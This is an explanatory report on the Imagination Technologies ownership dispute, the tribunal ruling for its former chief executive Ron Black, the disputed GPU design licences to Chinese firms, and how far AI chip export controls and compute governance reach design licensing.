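# What the Imagination Technologies affair means for semiconductor security and compute governance

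## What happened at Imagination Technologies?

Imagination Technologies is a British company, based in Kings Langley, Hertfordshire, that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that do many calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens and now widely use them to train and run AI. Imagination licenses design IP, meaning reusable chip designs and the know-how behind them, to other firms for use in their own chips. It does not make chips itself. The company says that more than 250 million devices containing its designs shipped in 2025.

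In 2017 a private equity firm called Canyon Bridge bought Imagination Technologies, almost entirely with Chinese state-backed money. A chief executive lost his job in the dispute that followed, which came before two committees of MPs and an employment tribunal. The dispute also bears on how governments try to control advanced computing. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to named recipients. Ownership screening is government review of who acquires a company or asset, with power to block the deal or attach conditions. Compute governance is the broader use of control over AI chips and computing power to govern who can develop AI, and how. All of these are hard to apply to a company like Imagination, because much of what it owns is its engineers' knowledge.

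Much of the story depends on a single source, Ron Black, who ran Imagination from the beginning of 2019 until April 2020. The tribunal has upheld some of his claims, but no tribunal finding supports others, including the most serious ones.

### The loss of Apple and the sale

Imagination supplied the GPU designs in Apple's mobile devices for more than a decade. In 2017 Apple said it would use its own designs, and Imagination's shares fell sharply. Later that year Canyon Bridge bought the company for £550m and took it off the London Stock Exchange (Ingham, 2026, *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future*). American regulators had blocked Canyon Bridge's bid for a US chip company shortly before.

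Ray Bingham, a co-founder of Canyon Bridge who became Imagination's chairman, described the purchase to MPs at the Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020). He said that losing Apple had for a time cost Imagination about half its revenue. He maintained that Canyon Bridge had honoured its 2017 promise to ministers to keep the headquarters and workforce in Britain.

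Most of the money came from investors led by China Reform, a Chinese state investment company. Black says that Canyon Bridge told him "unequivocally" that China Reform would be a passive investor, interested only in returns. His main commercial success was winning Apple back with a multi-year licence in 2020. Bingham called his handling of it "masterful", even after dismissing him. Imagination still lost money. In a factsheet for MPs, Bingham, Kao and Kuo (2020), the three partners of Canyon Bridge, put research spending for 2019 at $73m, or 84% of revenue, and the number of staff at about 850, with some 550 in Britain.

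### The meeting in Beijing

Black told MPs in May 2026, at the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026) hearing, that China Reform had arranged to see him alone in Beijing in 2019. He said they met in a teahouse late on a Sunday night, without the Canyon Bridge partners who would normally stand between a chief executive and the fund's investors. By his account, China Reform asked him to work for it directly, transfer the technology and the British engineers' knowledge to Chinese engineers, and then lay the British engineers off. Black says he would have made a lot of money but refused on grounds of national security.

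Black had told the BBC much the same story for *China's investment spree in UK gave it access to military-grade technology* in November 2025, but there he said "I think" before the words he attributed to China Reform's representative. He is the only source for the conversation in both accounts. He says he also gave the account in his tribunal case, but the tribunal's 2026 decisions on compensation contain no finding about it.

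China Reform did not comment to the BBC on his allegations. Canyon Bridge replied that it and its advisers had "sourced and led exclusively" the purchase of Imagination, but did not address what was said in a teahouse two years later. Imagination said that it had always complied with export and trade law and that its technology is not used in military products. The closest thing to a rebuttal came earlier, in May 2020, when Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that his own dealings with China Reform had been wholly commercial and that he had no reason to think the Chinese state was targeting the company. Both he and Black could be telling the truth if Black is right that the partners were not in the room.

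Black gave evidence at the same hearing but did not mention Beijing. When an MP asked whether he knew of any efforts to move Imagination's activities to China, he said his contract prevented him from answering. Bingham said he lacked the authority to release Black from that restriction without the board. Black has since said that he went to the tribunal mainly to make the confidential information public. That explains why he did not disclose it sooner, though by then he was also seeking a very large sum of money.

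### April 2020

In the autumn of 2019, China Reform began to press for a place closer to the board. Bingham said it thought this would let it help Imagination more in the Chinese market, and that "the initiative was certainly theirs". The plan led to an emergency board meeting, scheduled for Tuesday 7 April 2020, to appoint four new directors. Design & Reuse's *Does China Have Imagination?* listed the sitting board as Bingham, his partners John Kao and Peter Kuo, and Black. The new directors would therefore have held half the seats, or a majority if Black left.

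Three of the four came from China Reform, as Bingham told MPs, and the fourth, an Australian citizen, did not, though press reports commonly describe all four as China Reform's people. Black told the BBC that the four had "no understanding of semiconductors", while Bingham, who knew three of them, pointed to careers at Western firms such as Goldman Sachs.

Black says he tried to raise the alarm beforehand with his local MP, another MP known as a China hawk, and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He summed up each response to the Business and Trade Committee as "nothing". He gave the BBC a milder account, saying his contacts in government were sympathetic but regarded it as a private business matter.

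On Monday 6 April he resigned, and other senior executives left with him. Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China* reports that Steve Evans, the chief product officer, wrote that he would not work for a company "effectively controlled by the Chinese government". John Rayfield, the chief technical officer, told MPs he resigned because he thought selling designs in the United States would become very difficult with those directors in place, and Imagination could not prosper without that market.

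The resignations prompted Oliver Dowden, the Culture Secretary, to intervene, and the board meeting did not go ahead. ITPro's *GCHQ and NCSC alerted over Imagination Technologies Chinese takeover* reported that the chairs of four Commons committees wrote jointly to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asking that GCHQ assess the security implications of any change to the board. Tom Tugendhat, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Black and Bingham on 8 April.

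Tugendhat believed that China Reform backed down about a day before the meeting, once the plan was public and ministers had objected. Bingham would not confirm the timing. He said that managers, lawyers, political advisers and Dowden's office had all advised against the appointments, and he offered the withdrawal as proof that Canyon Bridge's partners were "fully in charge". This is rather weak proof, because he said in the same session that China Reform had "strongly encouraged" the nominations and had then "agreed to stand down", which suggests that it had a say and changed its mind.

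Once the plan was dropped, Black wanted to withdraw his resignation. Bingham agreed orally but not in writing. The company told staff that it was "business as usual" and put out a press release. Black spent 7 and 8 April trying to get written confirmation. On Friday 10 April Bingham rang and dismissed him. The only reason Black was given was that the dismissal was in the company's best interests. Imagination announced that he was stepping down with immediate effect, and Dahad (2020) noticed that it had already removed him from its website. Bingham became acting chief executive. Three days later he and his partners wrote to Tugendhat that the board changes "are no longer taking place".

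### What the tribunal decided

Black sued Imagination, IMG Technologies LLC, and the three Canyon Bridge partners personally. The Employment Tribunal case, *Dr R Black v Imagination Technologies Group Ltd and Others*, took almost six years. The tribunal found for Black on liability in a judgment dated 5 December 2024 and issued a redacted version on 13 January 2025.

The case centred on "protected disclosures", the term in British employment law for reports of suspected wrongdoing that an employer may not punish a worker for making. Lennox (2024), in *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal*, described Black's disclosures as warnings about the risks of moving the company's headquarters to China in return for investment. According to Flaherty, in *Imagination CEO to retire, China tribunal reports*, they also included concerns about Kuo.

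The Employment Tribunal (2026) restated its main findings in its written reasons on compensation, dated 6 March 2026. It found that Black's protected disclosures were the primary reason for his dismissal. A secondary reason was his conduct on 6 April in co-ordinating the executives' resignations and bringing bad publicity and outside scrutiny on the company. The tribunal put his share of the blame at 20%. It also concluded that his employment at Imagination would have ended within six months anyway, for another reason, so it counted only his losses for the six months from 10 April 2020. Black had asked for his job back but dropped the request when he learned of that limit.

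The tribunal found that the three directors had different motives. Kuo had wanted Black out for some time, at least partly because of what Black had disclosed about him. Kao had lost faith in Black over the mass resignation. Bingham had been willing to keep Black, but went along with the other two to hold the board together and "due to pressure from China Reform". That last finding is probably the most important for understanding who controlled Imagination. Bingham had told MPs that the fund's Chinese investors had "no say in the company's governance or in the selection of management", but the tribunal found that one of them had exerted pressure over the removal of the chief executive.

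The tribunal was scathing about Imagination's procedure. The company had held no investigation or hearing, and it refused Black an appeal. The panel "could not see how this could have been worse at all" and raised the award by 25%, the maximum.

The Employment Tribunal (2026) had already ordered payment of $1,997,257 on 26 January. The largest items were:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost bonuses, including a one-in-three chance of $1m for the Apple deal | about $583,000 |
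| Twelve months' pay in lieu of notice | $472,366 |
| Six months' lost earnings | $236,183 |
| Dismissal of Black's wife, who also worked for the company | £50,500 |
| Injury to feelings | £27,000 |

The 25% increase and the 20% reduction cancel out where both apply (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). The listed items come to roughly $1.4m, and the total is higher because it allows for tax. Black told MPs that his statement of loss had been $257m, so he recovered about 0.8% of it.

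A tribunal heard the case over six days and ordered Imagination to pay, so some of the trade press has been wrong to call this a settlement. Harold, in *A new CEO, a cleared deck*, correctly put the amount in the low single-digit millions but called it a "final settlement". The mistake may have arisen because the two sides did agree several of the component sums and the final conversion into dollars.

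The tribunal also did not decide whether anyone improperly transferred Imagination's technology to China after Black left. At the compensation stage, it considered his bonus, his and his wife's dismissals, his share of the blame and the company's failure to follow procedure. A win on liability does not settle the question either, because the law protects a worker who reasonably believes what he reports, whether or not it proves true. The BBC states as fact that the technology went to China after his departure. Two anonymous whistleblowers have made detailed allegations about licences that Imagination later sold to the Chinese chip firms Moore Threads and Biren Technology. The company denies any deal aimed at helping a state to use its technology, and calls the arrangements "entirely normal" and "limited in scope".

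The case papers might help to settle this. The Times, The Guardian and UK-China Transparency, a group that investigates ties between the two countries, have all asked for them. UK-China Transparency lost its application in April 2026 and asked the tribunal to reconsider. The Employment Tribunal (2026) refused on 8 May. The judge conceded that she had wrongly written that the group never narrowed its request. But she held that the group's purpose was to research the Chinese Communist Party's conduct in the technology industry, whereas open justice gives outsiders access to papers so that they can understand how a court reached its decision. The group had also missed the hearing.

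### The company in late 2026

Canyon Bridge still owns Imagination. Bingham is executive chairman. Markus Mosen, who previously built up the chip company WeEn Semiconductors, took over as chief executive in 2026 from an interim appointee, Didier Lamouche.

Imagination's revenue fell 39.7% in 2025, to $65.1m, mainly because a long-standing customer relationship ended, a familiar problem for the company. Ingham reports that the customer is thought to be Apple. Telecompaper's *Imagination Technologies revenue hit by end of long-term contract* reports that licensing revenue dropped by $44.5m while royalties rose slightly. The 2019 figures in the partners' factsheet imply revenue of about $87m, so Imagination is now smaller than when Black ran it. China provides roughly 18% of its revenue and the United States about 31%.

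In the accounts, which became public in October 2026, the directors reported "material uncertainty" over the company's future. The company did not have enough cash to meet the conditions of a $100m loan that the American firm Fortress made in 2024. Canyon Bridge has put in another $37m this year. Imagination says that trading has since "strengthened significantly", that its cash position is much better than the accounts suggest, and that it has signed a long-term deal in consumer devices.

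Canyon Bridge gave up on a stock market listing for Imagination in 2023. In 2025 it also gave up on a $1bn sale, as TipRanks' *chip maker imagination technologies abandons 1b sale after trump tariffs hit* reported, and blamed "poor market conditions". Harold, writing before the latest accounts, thought the company could sell for several billion dollars now that Black's claim was out of the way. That looks optimistic for a company with $65m of revenue, and Harold himself says that the Chinese money behind Canyon Bridge would complicate a purchase for any buyer, and that an American or European buyer would inevitably face a regulatory review. In October 2026 Imagination said that "no sale of the business is currently under active consideration".

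## Is control of GPU designs control over AI computing power?

A government that wants to limit a rival's AI development needs a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers can perform. Whoever controls that step can deny it to others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that AI chips offer one. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide, a government can count them and keep them from particular buyers, and very few companies can make them. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone who has a copy can make another.

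A GPU design is more like an algorithm than a chip in this respect, because it consists of files and the engineers' understanding of why the files look as they do. People who fear that Imagination gave away something vital to China's AI industry still tend to treat its designs as a chokepoint. Whether they are right depends on what the licensees received and what they still had to find elsewhere.

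### What a licensee receives

A standard licence lets a company put a finished GPU design into a chip largely as supplied. The licensee gets the blueprint, documents on how to connect and use the GPU, and some help from Imagination's engineers. It does not learn why the engineers arranged the circuits as they did.

An architectural licence lets a customer modify a design or build on its architecture. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology* describes such a licensee as designing a GPU from scratch, with its own execution units, data pipelines and caches. Imagination has to explain much more to this kind of customer, because nobody can safely change a circuit without knowing what else depends on it.

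Knowledge transfer is training and documents that teach a licensee how a design was made and how to change it. Any licence includes some of it, so the dispute over Imagination's Chinese deals is largely about how much the company taught its licensees.

Even a very well-trained licensee of a GPU design has only part of a chip. *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the prospectus for the Shanghai listing of the Beijing GPU designer Moore Threads, shows what remains to be done. It describes the network that moves data around inside the company's chips and the links that let many chips work together. Moore Threads also had to write drivers, a compiler and separate software libraries for neural networks, linear algebra and communication between GPUs. It owns no factory, so it pays a foundry to make chips from its completed layout. If the first chips do not work, it has to find the fault and pay again.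 It buys memory from other firms and uses contractors to package and test the chips.

### The disputed licences

UK-China Transparency alleges that in 2020 Imagination began to transfer core assets to three Chinese firms, Moore Threads, Biren Technology and Innosilicon, through undisclosed and unusual deals. According to its source, a former Imagination employee, the firms received the material that comes with a normal licence, but Imagination's senior architects also shared their insights with the firms' engineers, and Imagination wrote new documents for the firms about the foundations of its designs. The source said these documents included internal specifications and the methods Imagination used to check that a design works.

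Jon Peddie Research's *Is Imagination Technologies China's backdoor to AI tech?* summarises similar accounts from former senior insiders about the architectural licences sold to Moore Threads and Biren. Imagination's engineers were to give step-by-step training in GPU development over two years, starting around 2021. One insider believed Imagination may "have given [the Chinese companies] the capability to make the technology".

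According to The Guardian, however, both of its insiders left before the training was complete. They can describe what Imagination planned and how the training started, but not how much the Chinese engineers had learned by the end. Black went further than this evidence allows when he told the Business and Trade Committee that UK-China Transparency had found people who took part in "the full transfer of the technology and the knowledge".

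Imagination confirms much of the outline. It says it sells architectural licences whose contents vary by customer, and that customers need training to adapt its technology "for their permitted use only". It denies transferring its assets to third parties in China or teaching customers everything they would need to design their own GPUs, which it says would make no strategic sense. That argument, though good for an ordinary company, is weaker here because the critics' complaint is that Imagination's owners had interests other than its commercial success. On the other hand, UK-China Transparency's source expected the company to close once the knowledge had gone, but it is still in business and releasing new designs.

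The company also says that its contracts prohibit military use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, doubts that a firm in its position can ensure that customers comply. UK-China Transparency points out that an executive director of Moore Threads is also a director of another firm, which it says has supplied GPUs to a major Chinese arms manufacturer. The shared director links the two companies, but does not show that Imagination's technology passed from Moore Threads to the other firm.

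### The Apple precedent

UK-China Transparency's source said that Imagination's architects had shared their insights like this with only one earlier customer, Apple. Apple then built up its own design team and decided to do without Imagination, which is the clearest example of what a licensor has to fear.

Imagination could stop future deliveries to Apple, but Apple's engineers kept the knowledge they already had. Apple later came back for a licence, so Imagination presumably still held rights that Apple preferred to pay for. The example supports the insiders' fear that a well-taught customer can leave, though it took an exceptionally rich customer many years. Apple could also have its own design made with the best process available at TSMC, the world's leading foundry, based in Taiwan. Moore Threads and Biren have since lost that advantage.

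### Testing the chokepoint claim

GPU designs are a chokepoint only if they have few suppliers and those suppliers can refuse a buyer. The refused buyer must also have no good substitute, and the lack of a design must be what limits its computing power.

Few companies license GPU designs. Imagination's main rivals are Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in most smartphones, and VeriSilicon, which is based in Shanghai. The British and American governments have no obvious way to make VeriSilicon refuse a Chinese customer. The number of licensors also matters less for AI than for phones, because Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, designs its own GPUs and sells them as finished products.

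A licensor can refuse new business, as Arm did in 2022 when it declined to sell Alibaba its most advanced processor designs. In October 2023 the United States added Moore Threads and Biren to its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before providing listed organisations with items subject to US export rules. Tom's Hardware concluded that Imagination could no longer supply either company. But refusal only withholds what the supplier has not yet delivered. AI chips wear out and become outdated, so a country that is cut off from them has to keep finding replacements, whereas a customer that has received a design and training still has the files and its engineers' knowledge. Black made a similar point to the Business and Trade Committee when he described Imagination's value as 35 years of institutional knowledge.

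Imagination has little commercial leverage left either. China accounted for 18% of its 2025 revenue, or about $12m. According to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), Moore Threads took in $257m in the first half of 2026. That is almost four times Imagination's revenue for all of 2025.

Buyers of GPU designs appear to have substitutes. A Chinese brokerage note on the Moore Threads and MetaX listings, *摩尔线程、沐曦股份 IPO 首发成功* (2025), lists Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon among the Chinese companies that have brought out AI chips of their own design. MetaX describes itself in its Shanghai prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), as a developer of its own GPUs, from the chip to the computing platform. New designers can also use RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands that a processor understands), without paying for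 a licence. RISC-V is far from a finished GPU, but it saves them from having to license or invent an instruction set.

The word "self-developed" in these prospectuses deserves some scepticism, because Chinese chip companies are selling shares to investors who prize independence from foreign technology. Moore Threads says that the core technologies of its newest products are all self-developed, which leaves room for older products to have used someone else's. It also says that buying licensed IP is common in the industry and speeds up design. Tom's Hardware notes that a company can develop its own architecture and still take some of its underlying design decisions from Imagination.

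### What the licensees built

The link between Imagination's designs and products is clearest for Innosilicon, which has publicly acknowledged using them. Peddie, in *Imagination's Chinese partners now running DeepSeek*, estimates that Innosilicon's Fantasy II board performs about 40 trillion operations a second on AI work. He thinks that is enough to run the small versions of DeepSeek's language models that people use on their own computers. Training a leading model takes far more computing power.

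In *Imagination's GPU Adds DirectX 11*, Byrne names Moore Threads as a customer for Imagination's BXT, a design aimed at PCs and cloud-gaming servers. Biren says it uses its own architecture, and nobody has publicly tied a particular Biren chip to an Imagination design.

Moore Threads' quick start suggests that licensed technology helped. The company was founded in June 2020 and had its first mass-produced chip on sale in the second half of 2022. Its prospectus shows that in 2022 it paid 70m yuan (about $10m) for IP licences from its second-largest supplier that year, which it calls only "Supplier J". The date would fit Imagination, but also many other IP vendors. Moore Threads' staff brought expertise too, since the company says that most of its core team came from leading international companies.

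In 2022, most of the company's revenue came from about 174,000 desktop graphics chips, sold at an average of 184 yuan (roughly $27) each. It reported no revenue from AI computing products in 2022 or 2023, but they brought in 78% of its main revenue in 2024 and 95% in the first half of 2025.

So Moore Threads became an AI chip company commercially only after the United States had blacklisted it. What it learned from Imagination may have taken a few years to produce results, or its AI chips may draw little on a British design for gaming servers. The sales figures fit both explanations, and only a close comparison of the designs could show which is right.

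Moore Threads' AI business was still small in mid-2025. In the first half of that year, it sold 1,695 separate AI boards at an average of about 58,000 yuan, plus five large clusters that contain many more boards. At that price, its total AI revenue for the period would have bought about 11,500 boards. This is probably a reasonable rough estimate of its sales, although the clusters also include servers and networking equipment and may use different boards. TechNode's *Moore Threads unveils new Huagang GPU architecture at MUSA developer conference* (2025) reports the company's claim that its newest architecture can link up to 100,000 GPUs in one cluster. At its early 2025 rate, Moore Threads would have needed more than four years of sales to fill a cluster of that size.

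Moore Threads' sales have since grown quickly. Its *2025年年度报告* (2026) gives revenue of 1.51bn yuan for 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded the total for all of 2025. But the company is one of several Chinese suppliers, and the others do not depend on it for their designs.

### What holds Chinese AI chips back

A GPU's speed depends partly on the factory that makes it. Imagination says its DXD design, the successor to BXT, performs at most 18 trillion low-precision operations a second at a clock speed of 1 GHz. It expects the design to reach 1.7 GHz when a foundry makes it with a 5-nanometre process, which would raise the figure to about 31 trillion. Byrne expects most Chinese licensees to use SMIC, China's leading foundry, whose process is less advanced, and so to get slower chips from the same design files as other licensees.

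Moore Threads did not have that handicap at first. TechInsights' *Moore Threads Chunxiao GPU TSMC N7 FinFET HKMG CMOS Process Digital Floorplan* identifies the GPU in the company's MTT S80 graphics card, launched in late 2022, as made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Moore Threads' largest supplier in both 2022 and 2023 was an unnamed firm that sold it wafers and test production runs. That firm was not among its top five suppliers in 2024, the first full year after the blacklisting. Biren ran into the same problem earlier. Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that TSMC had suspended production for Biren after new American rules came in. Biren still had the designs for its chips, but this did not help it get them made.

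Memory is the other hard limit. AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the leading ones use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have made nearly all of it. The MTT S80 has 16 GB of ordinary graphics memory, which TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Moore Threads MTT S80 M2008 Graphics Card* rates at 448 GB a second. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip with HBM, has 141 GB and moves 4.8 TB a second, almost eleven times as fast. Comparing a 2022 gaming card with a data-centre chip is hardly fair, but no GPU licence would close that gap without a supply of HBM.

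Moore Threads' accounts show how much it spent on IP and how much it had to pay suppliers in advance. Amounts are in millions of yuan, at about seven yuan to the dollar.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 46 | 124 | 438 | 702 |
| Research and development | 1,116 | 1,334 | 1,359 | 557 |
| Intangible assets bought, mainly IP licences | 126 | 163 | 36 | 62 |
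| Advance payments to suppliers, at period end | 48 | 76 | 567 | 1,135 |

Over the three and a half years, Moore Threads spent about 387m yuan on intangible assets and 4.4bn yuan on research and development. By June 2025 it had 1.1bn yuan tied up in advance payments, mainly for materials, which was more than it had earned in the previous six months. The company says that its needs have grown and that changed conditions mean it must order early. The materials include servers as well as wafers, so the figure does not measure chip shortages alone. Still, these are not the accounts one would expect from a company whose main difficulty was obtaining designs.

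GPU design is still hard. Moore Threads tells investors that GPU IP and software take years to build up, and it puts Nvidia's annual research budget at $12.9bn, roughly seventy times its own in 2024. It also says that Nvidia dominates through CUDA, the software that most AI developers already use. A licence from Imagination does not provide a substitute for CUDA. AI may lower the barrier to design faster than the barriers to chip and memory manufacturing, because engineers write much of a chip design as code and test it in simulation, and AI systems do that sort of work well. Foundries and memory makers need machines and materials that software cannot replace.

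Controlling Imagination's designs therefore gives only weak control over AI computing power. Refusing the licences in 2020 might have delayed Moore Threads and Biren by a year or more, and possibly cost them a good deal of money. It would not have stopped Huawei or affected the supply of wafers and memory, which limits all three companies. Imagination's current products also support this conclusion. *Imagination's E-Series unifies graphics and AI* (Peddie, 2026) describes designs for edge devices, which run AI locally rather than in a data centre. In Imagination's main demonstration, the GPU runs a language model with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop.

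### Whether the chip can be trusted

Control of designs matters more for integrity, meaning whether a chip does what its users and regulators believe it does. Several proposals for compute governance rely on whoever designs an AI chip to build in security features, such as a check on its location or a limit on its use.

In one version of a location check, a server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away (200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2). Network delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is. The weak point is the key, because anyone who has a copy can answer from a convenient address while the chip is somewhere else.

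A usage limit has a similar weakness. Imagination's E-Series contains a small processor that runs the GPU's firmware, manages all its events and sets priorities. That processor would be a natural place to enforce a limit, but anyone able to rewrite the firmware could switch the limit off there. A company with an architectural licence could leave the limit out of its own version of the design.

The best-known proposal in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location before they go abroad. This would help against the smuggling of Nvidia's chips, but it would not apply to a GPU that Moore Threads designs in Beijing and sells in China.

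Imagination's ownership raises the same worry about tampering from the other side, because so many devices contain its designs. But the allegations by Black and the former insiders are about knowledge leaving the company, not tampering with its designs. Chinese officials have similar suspicions about American chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. Firmer US demands for location checks would give Chinese customers more reason to buy from a Chinese designer.

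## How far do export controls on AI chips reach the licensing of designs?

When Imagination sold the disputed licences, neither Britain nor the United States had an export control written for AI chips. The former insiders say the deals were made in 2020 and the training was planned to run for two years from around 2021. The first American controls on AI chips came in October 2022, and the United States added Moore Threads and Biren to the Entity List a year later. Britain followed in March 2024, when the government told exporters about new entries for semiconductor technology, according to Strong & Herd's *NTE 2025/30 Export Controls*. If the insiders' dates are right, most of the training would have been over before any of these rules existed, though the last months could have overlapped with the American rules.

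Timing therefore explains much of why nobody stopped the deals, but even today's rules would not clearly stop a similar deal with a new Chinese company. They are mostly based on chip performance, and a GPU design can be far below the limits while its licensee learns how to design chips that exceed them.

### Separate entries for chips and for technology

Export control lists have separate entries for goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use the goods. The standard definition includes training and consulting as well as documents, so an engineer's explanation can count as technology.

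American regulations list AI chips under the code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the latest rule as covering both, along with associated software and technology. A company can therefore need a licence to send China the know-how for a 3A090 chip, even if it never ships a chip.

British law works similarly. The UK Government's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* (2024) required a licence to export a chip that passed a processing threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. A separate paragraph required a licence for the technology to develop or produce such a chip. In 2025 the government revised the chip test to target chips "most suitable for AI training", according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025). The current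 test has no data-transfer limit, so a designer can no longer avoid it by slowing the links between chips, as Nvidia did with its A800 after the United States used a similar limit in 2022.

The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) records that the entries moved into the main list of dual-use (civilian and military) items in December 2025. The UK Government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) sets the threshold at a "total processing performance" of 6,000. This is the number of trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each, so a chip reaches it at 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second (750 × 8 = 6,000). The list's second example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations, is wrong because it gives only 4,800 (300 × 16). The main American threshold in 2023 was 4,800, so the drafters may have copied the American examples and updated only the 8-bit one. The 6,000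 figure presumably prevails, but the error could confuse companies that use the list to check whether they are complying with the law.

For technology, the lists rely on the General Technology Note, whose common text appears in the Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021). Technology "required" for a controlled item stays under control even when someone applies it to an uncontrolled one. "Required" means the part responsible for reaching the controlled performance. A supplier of AI chip know-how therefore needs a licence even if the customer promises to use it to build a gaming card. The note exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair uncontrolled goods.

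An older entry, from the Wassenaar Arrangement, deals with processor designs directly. Under the arrangement, 42 countries agree on lists of military and dual-use items and then write them into their own laws. The British version of the entry, 3E002, covers technology for developing or producing a processor core that handles numbers of at least 32 bits and meets any one of three performance criteria. It applied in 2020, before the AI chip controls existed.

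### A worked example

Imagination's DXD design peaks at 18 trillion low-precision operations a second at 1 GHz, or about 31 trillion at 1.7 GHz. The British tests apply to it as follows.

| Control | Limit | DXD |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips (3A501) | Total processing performance of 6,000 or more | About 250 at 1.7 GHz, if the operations are 8-bit |
| Processor cores (3E002.a) | More than two simultaneous calculations on floating-point vectors | Depends on the internal layout |
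| Processor cores (3E002.b) | More than four 64-bit floating-point results per cycle | Depends on 64-bit support, which graphics seldom needs |
| Processor cores (3E002.c) | More than eight 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulates per cycle | About 9,000 low-precision ones, but integer-only formats do not count |

One DXD reaches about 4% of the AI chip threshold, so a chip would need 25 of them at full speed to cross it. Even if Imagination's figure is for 16-bit operations, the share is only about 8%. A licensee that puts one or two in a graphics chip is not making a controlled chip, so it does not need controlled AI chip technology. Know-how for combining 25 or more into a single working chip would need a licence.

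The processor-core tests are much harder. At 1 GHz, 18 trillion operations a second is 18,000 per clock cycle. The industry counts a multiply-accumulate (multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total) as two operations, so this is 9,000 multiply-accumulates per cycle, more than a thousand times the limit of eight. But the entry excludes integer-only formats, and GPUs do much of their low-precision AI work with integers. The vector test looks closer to what a GPU does, but it applies only if the core's vector registers, its small internal stores, hold at least 32 numbers each. Whether a GPU is a "microprocessor" core is also arguable, although a note to the entry includes digital array processors.

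Published figures are not enough to determine whether export controls cover Imagination's product, so the company has to classify it from internal specifications. Its claim that it has always complied with export law may well be true, but its engineers could still have taught Chinese customers a great deal.

### When American rules apply to a British design

US export controls can cover Imagination's designs even though the company is based in Britain. They apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than a set share of it, so they may cover a design that engineers in California helped to write.

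The foreign direct product rule goes further, covering certain items that companies make abroad with American technology or software, even if the items contain nothing American. Chip designers in most countries use American design software, so the rule reaches widely. Its version for AI chips applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster point out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, kept that scope in November 2026.

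Because the Entity List names recipients instead of setting performance limits, it covers even a GPU design far below the AI chip threshold if that design is subject to US rules. But listing a customer does not make a wholly British design subject to those rules. Whether Imagination could legally supply Moore Threads and Biren therefore depends on how each design was developed, though Tom's Hardware's conclusion that it no longer could is probably right in practice, because few GPU designs are made without American software or engineering.

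Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told the Business and Trade Committee in May 2026 that American controls follow an item after it leaves the country, which helps the US government see where it goes. British and other European controls do not follow items in this way. The United States also has a deemed export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Doussin said British rules would not necessarily apply to such a release.

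In 2024, British regulations prohibited the unlicensed "export or 'transfer by electronic means'" of the technology they listed. An engineer needs a licence to email a controlled specification to Beijing, but explaining it in person to a Chinese visitor in Kings Langley is neither an export nor an electronic transfer. Britain restricts some transfers within the country, but mainly those that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. American law could still cover the conversation if the technology is subject to US export rules, because those rules also restrict releases to foreign nationals in third countries.

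The missing British rule matters more for Imagination than for a company that ships chips, because the most serious allegations are about teaching.

### Arm and Alibaba

Controls can nevertheless stop a design licence, as Arm's dealings with Alibaba show. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell Alibaba either version of its Neoverse V data-centre processor design, V1 or V2. According to a Reuters summary carried by Rappler, Arm had concluded that the United States and Britain would not approve the sale because the designs' performance was too high. The newspaper's sources linked the restriction to the Wassenaar lists. This was the first known case of Arm deciding that it could not export its most advanced designs to China.

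The arithmetic fits the Wassenaar explanation. According to Arm's specifications, a V1 core has two 256-bit vector units, which together can produce eight 64-bit results per cycle (2 × 256 ÷ 64). The processor-core entry applies above four. Arm's less powerful Neoverse N2 has two 128-bit units and produces four, so it is within the limit.

Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* puts more weight on the American rules of October 2022, which restricted technology for supercomputers above 100 petaflops (100 million billion 64-bit calculations a second). It says the Neoverse V designs count as American technology. Arm has large operations in the United States, so both sets of rules may have applied. Silicon UK's *ARM Refuses To Sell Advanced Chip Designs To Alibaba* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, who said companies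 like Arm now had to work out whether their designs met or exceeded the technical limits in the October rules.

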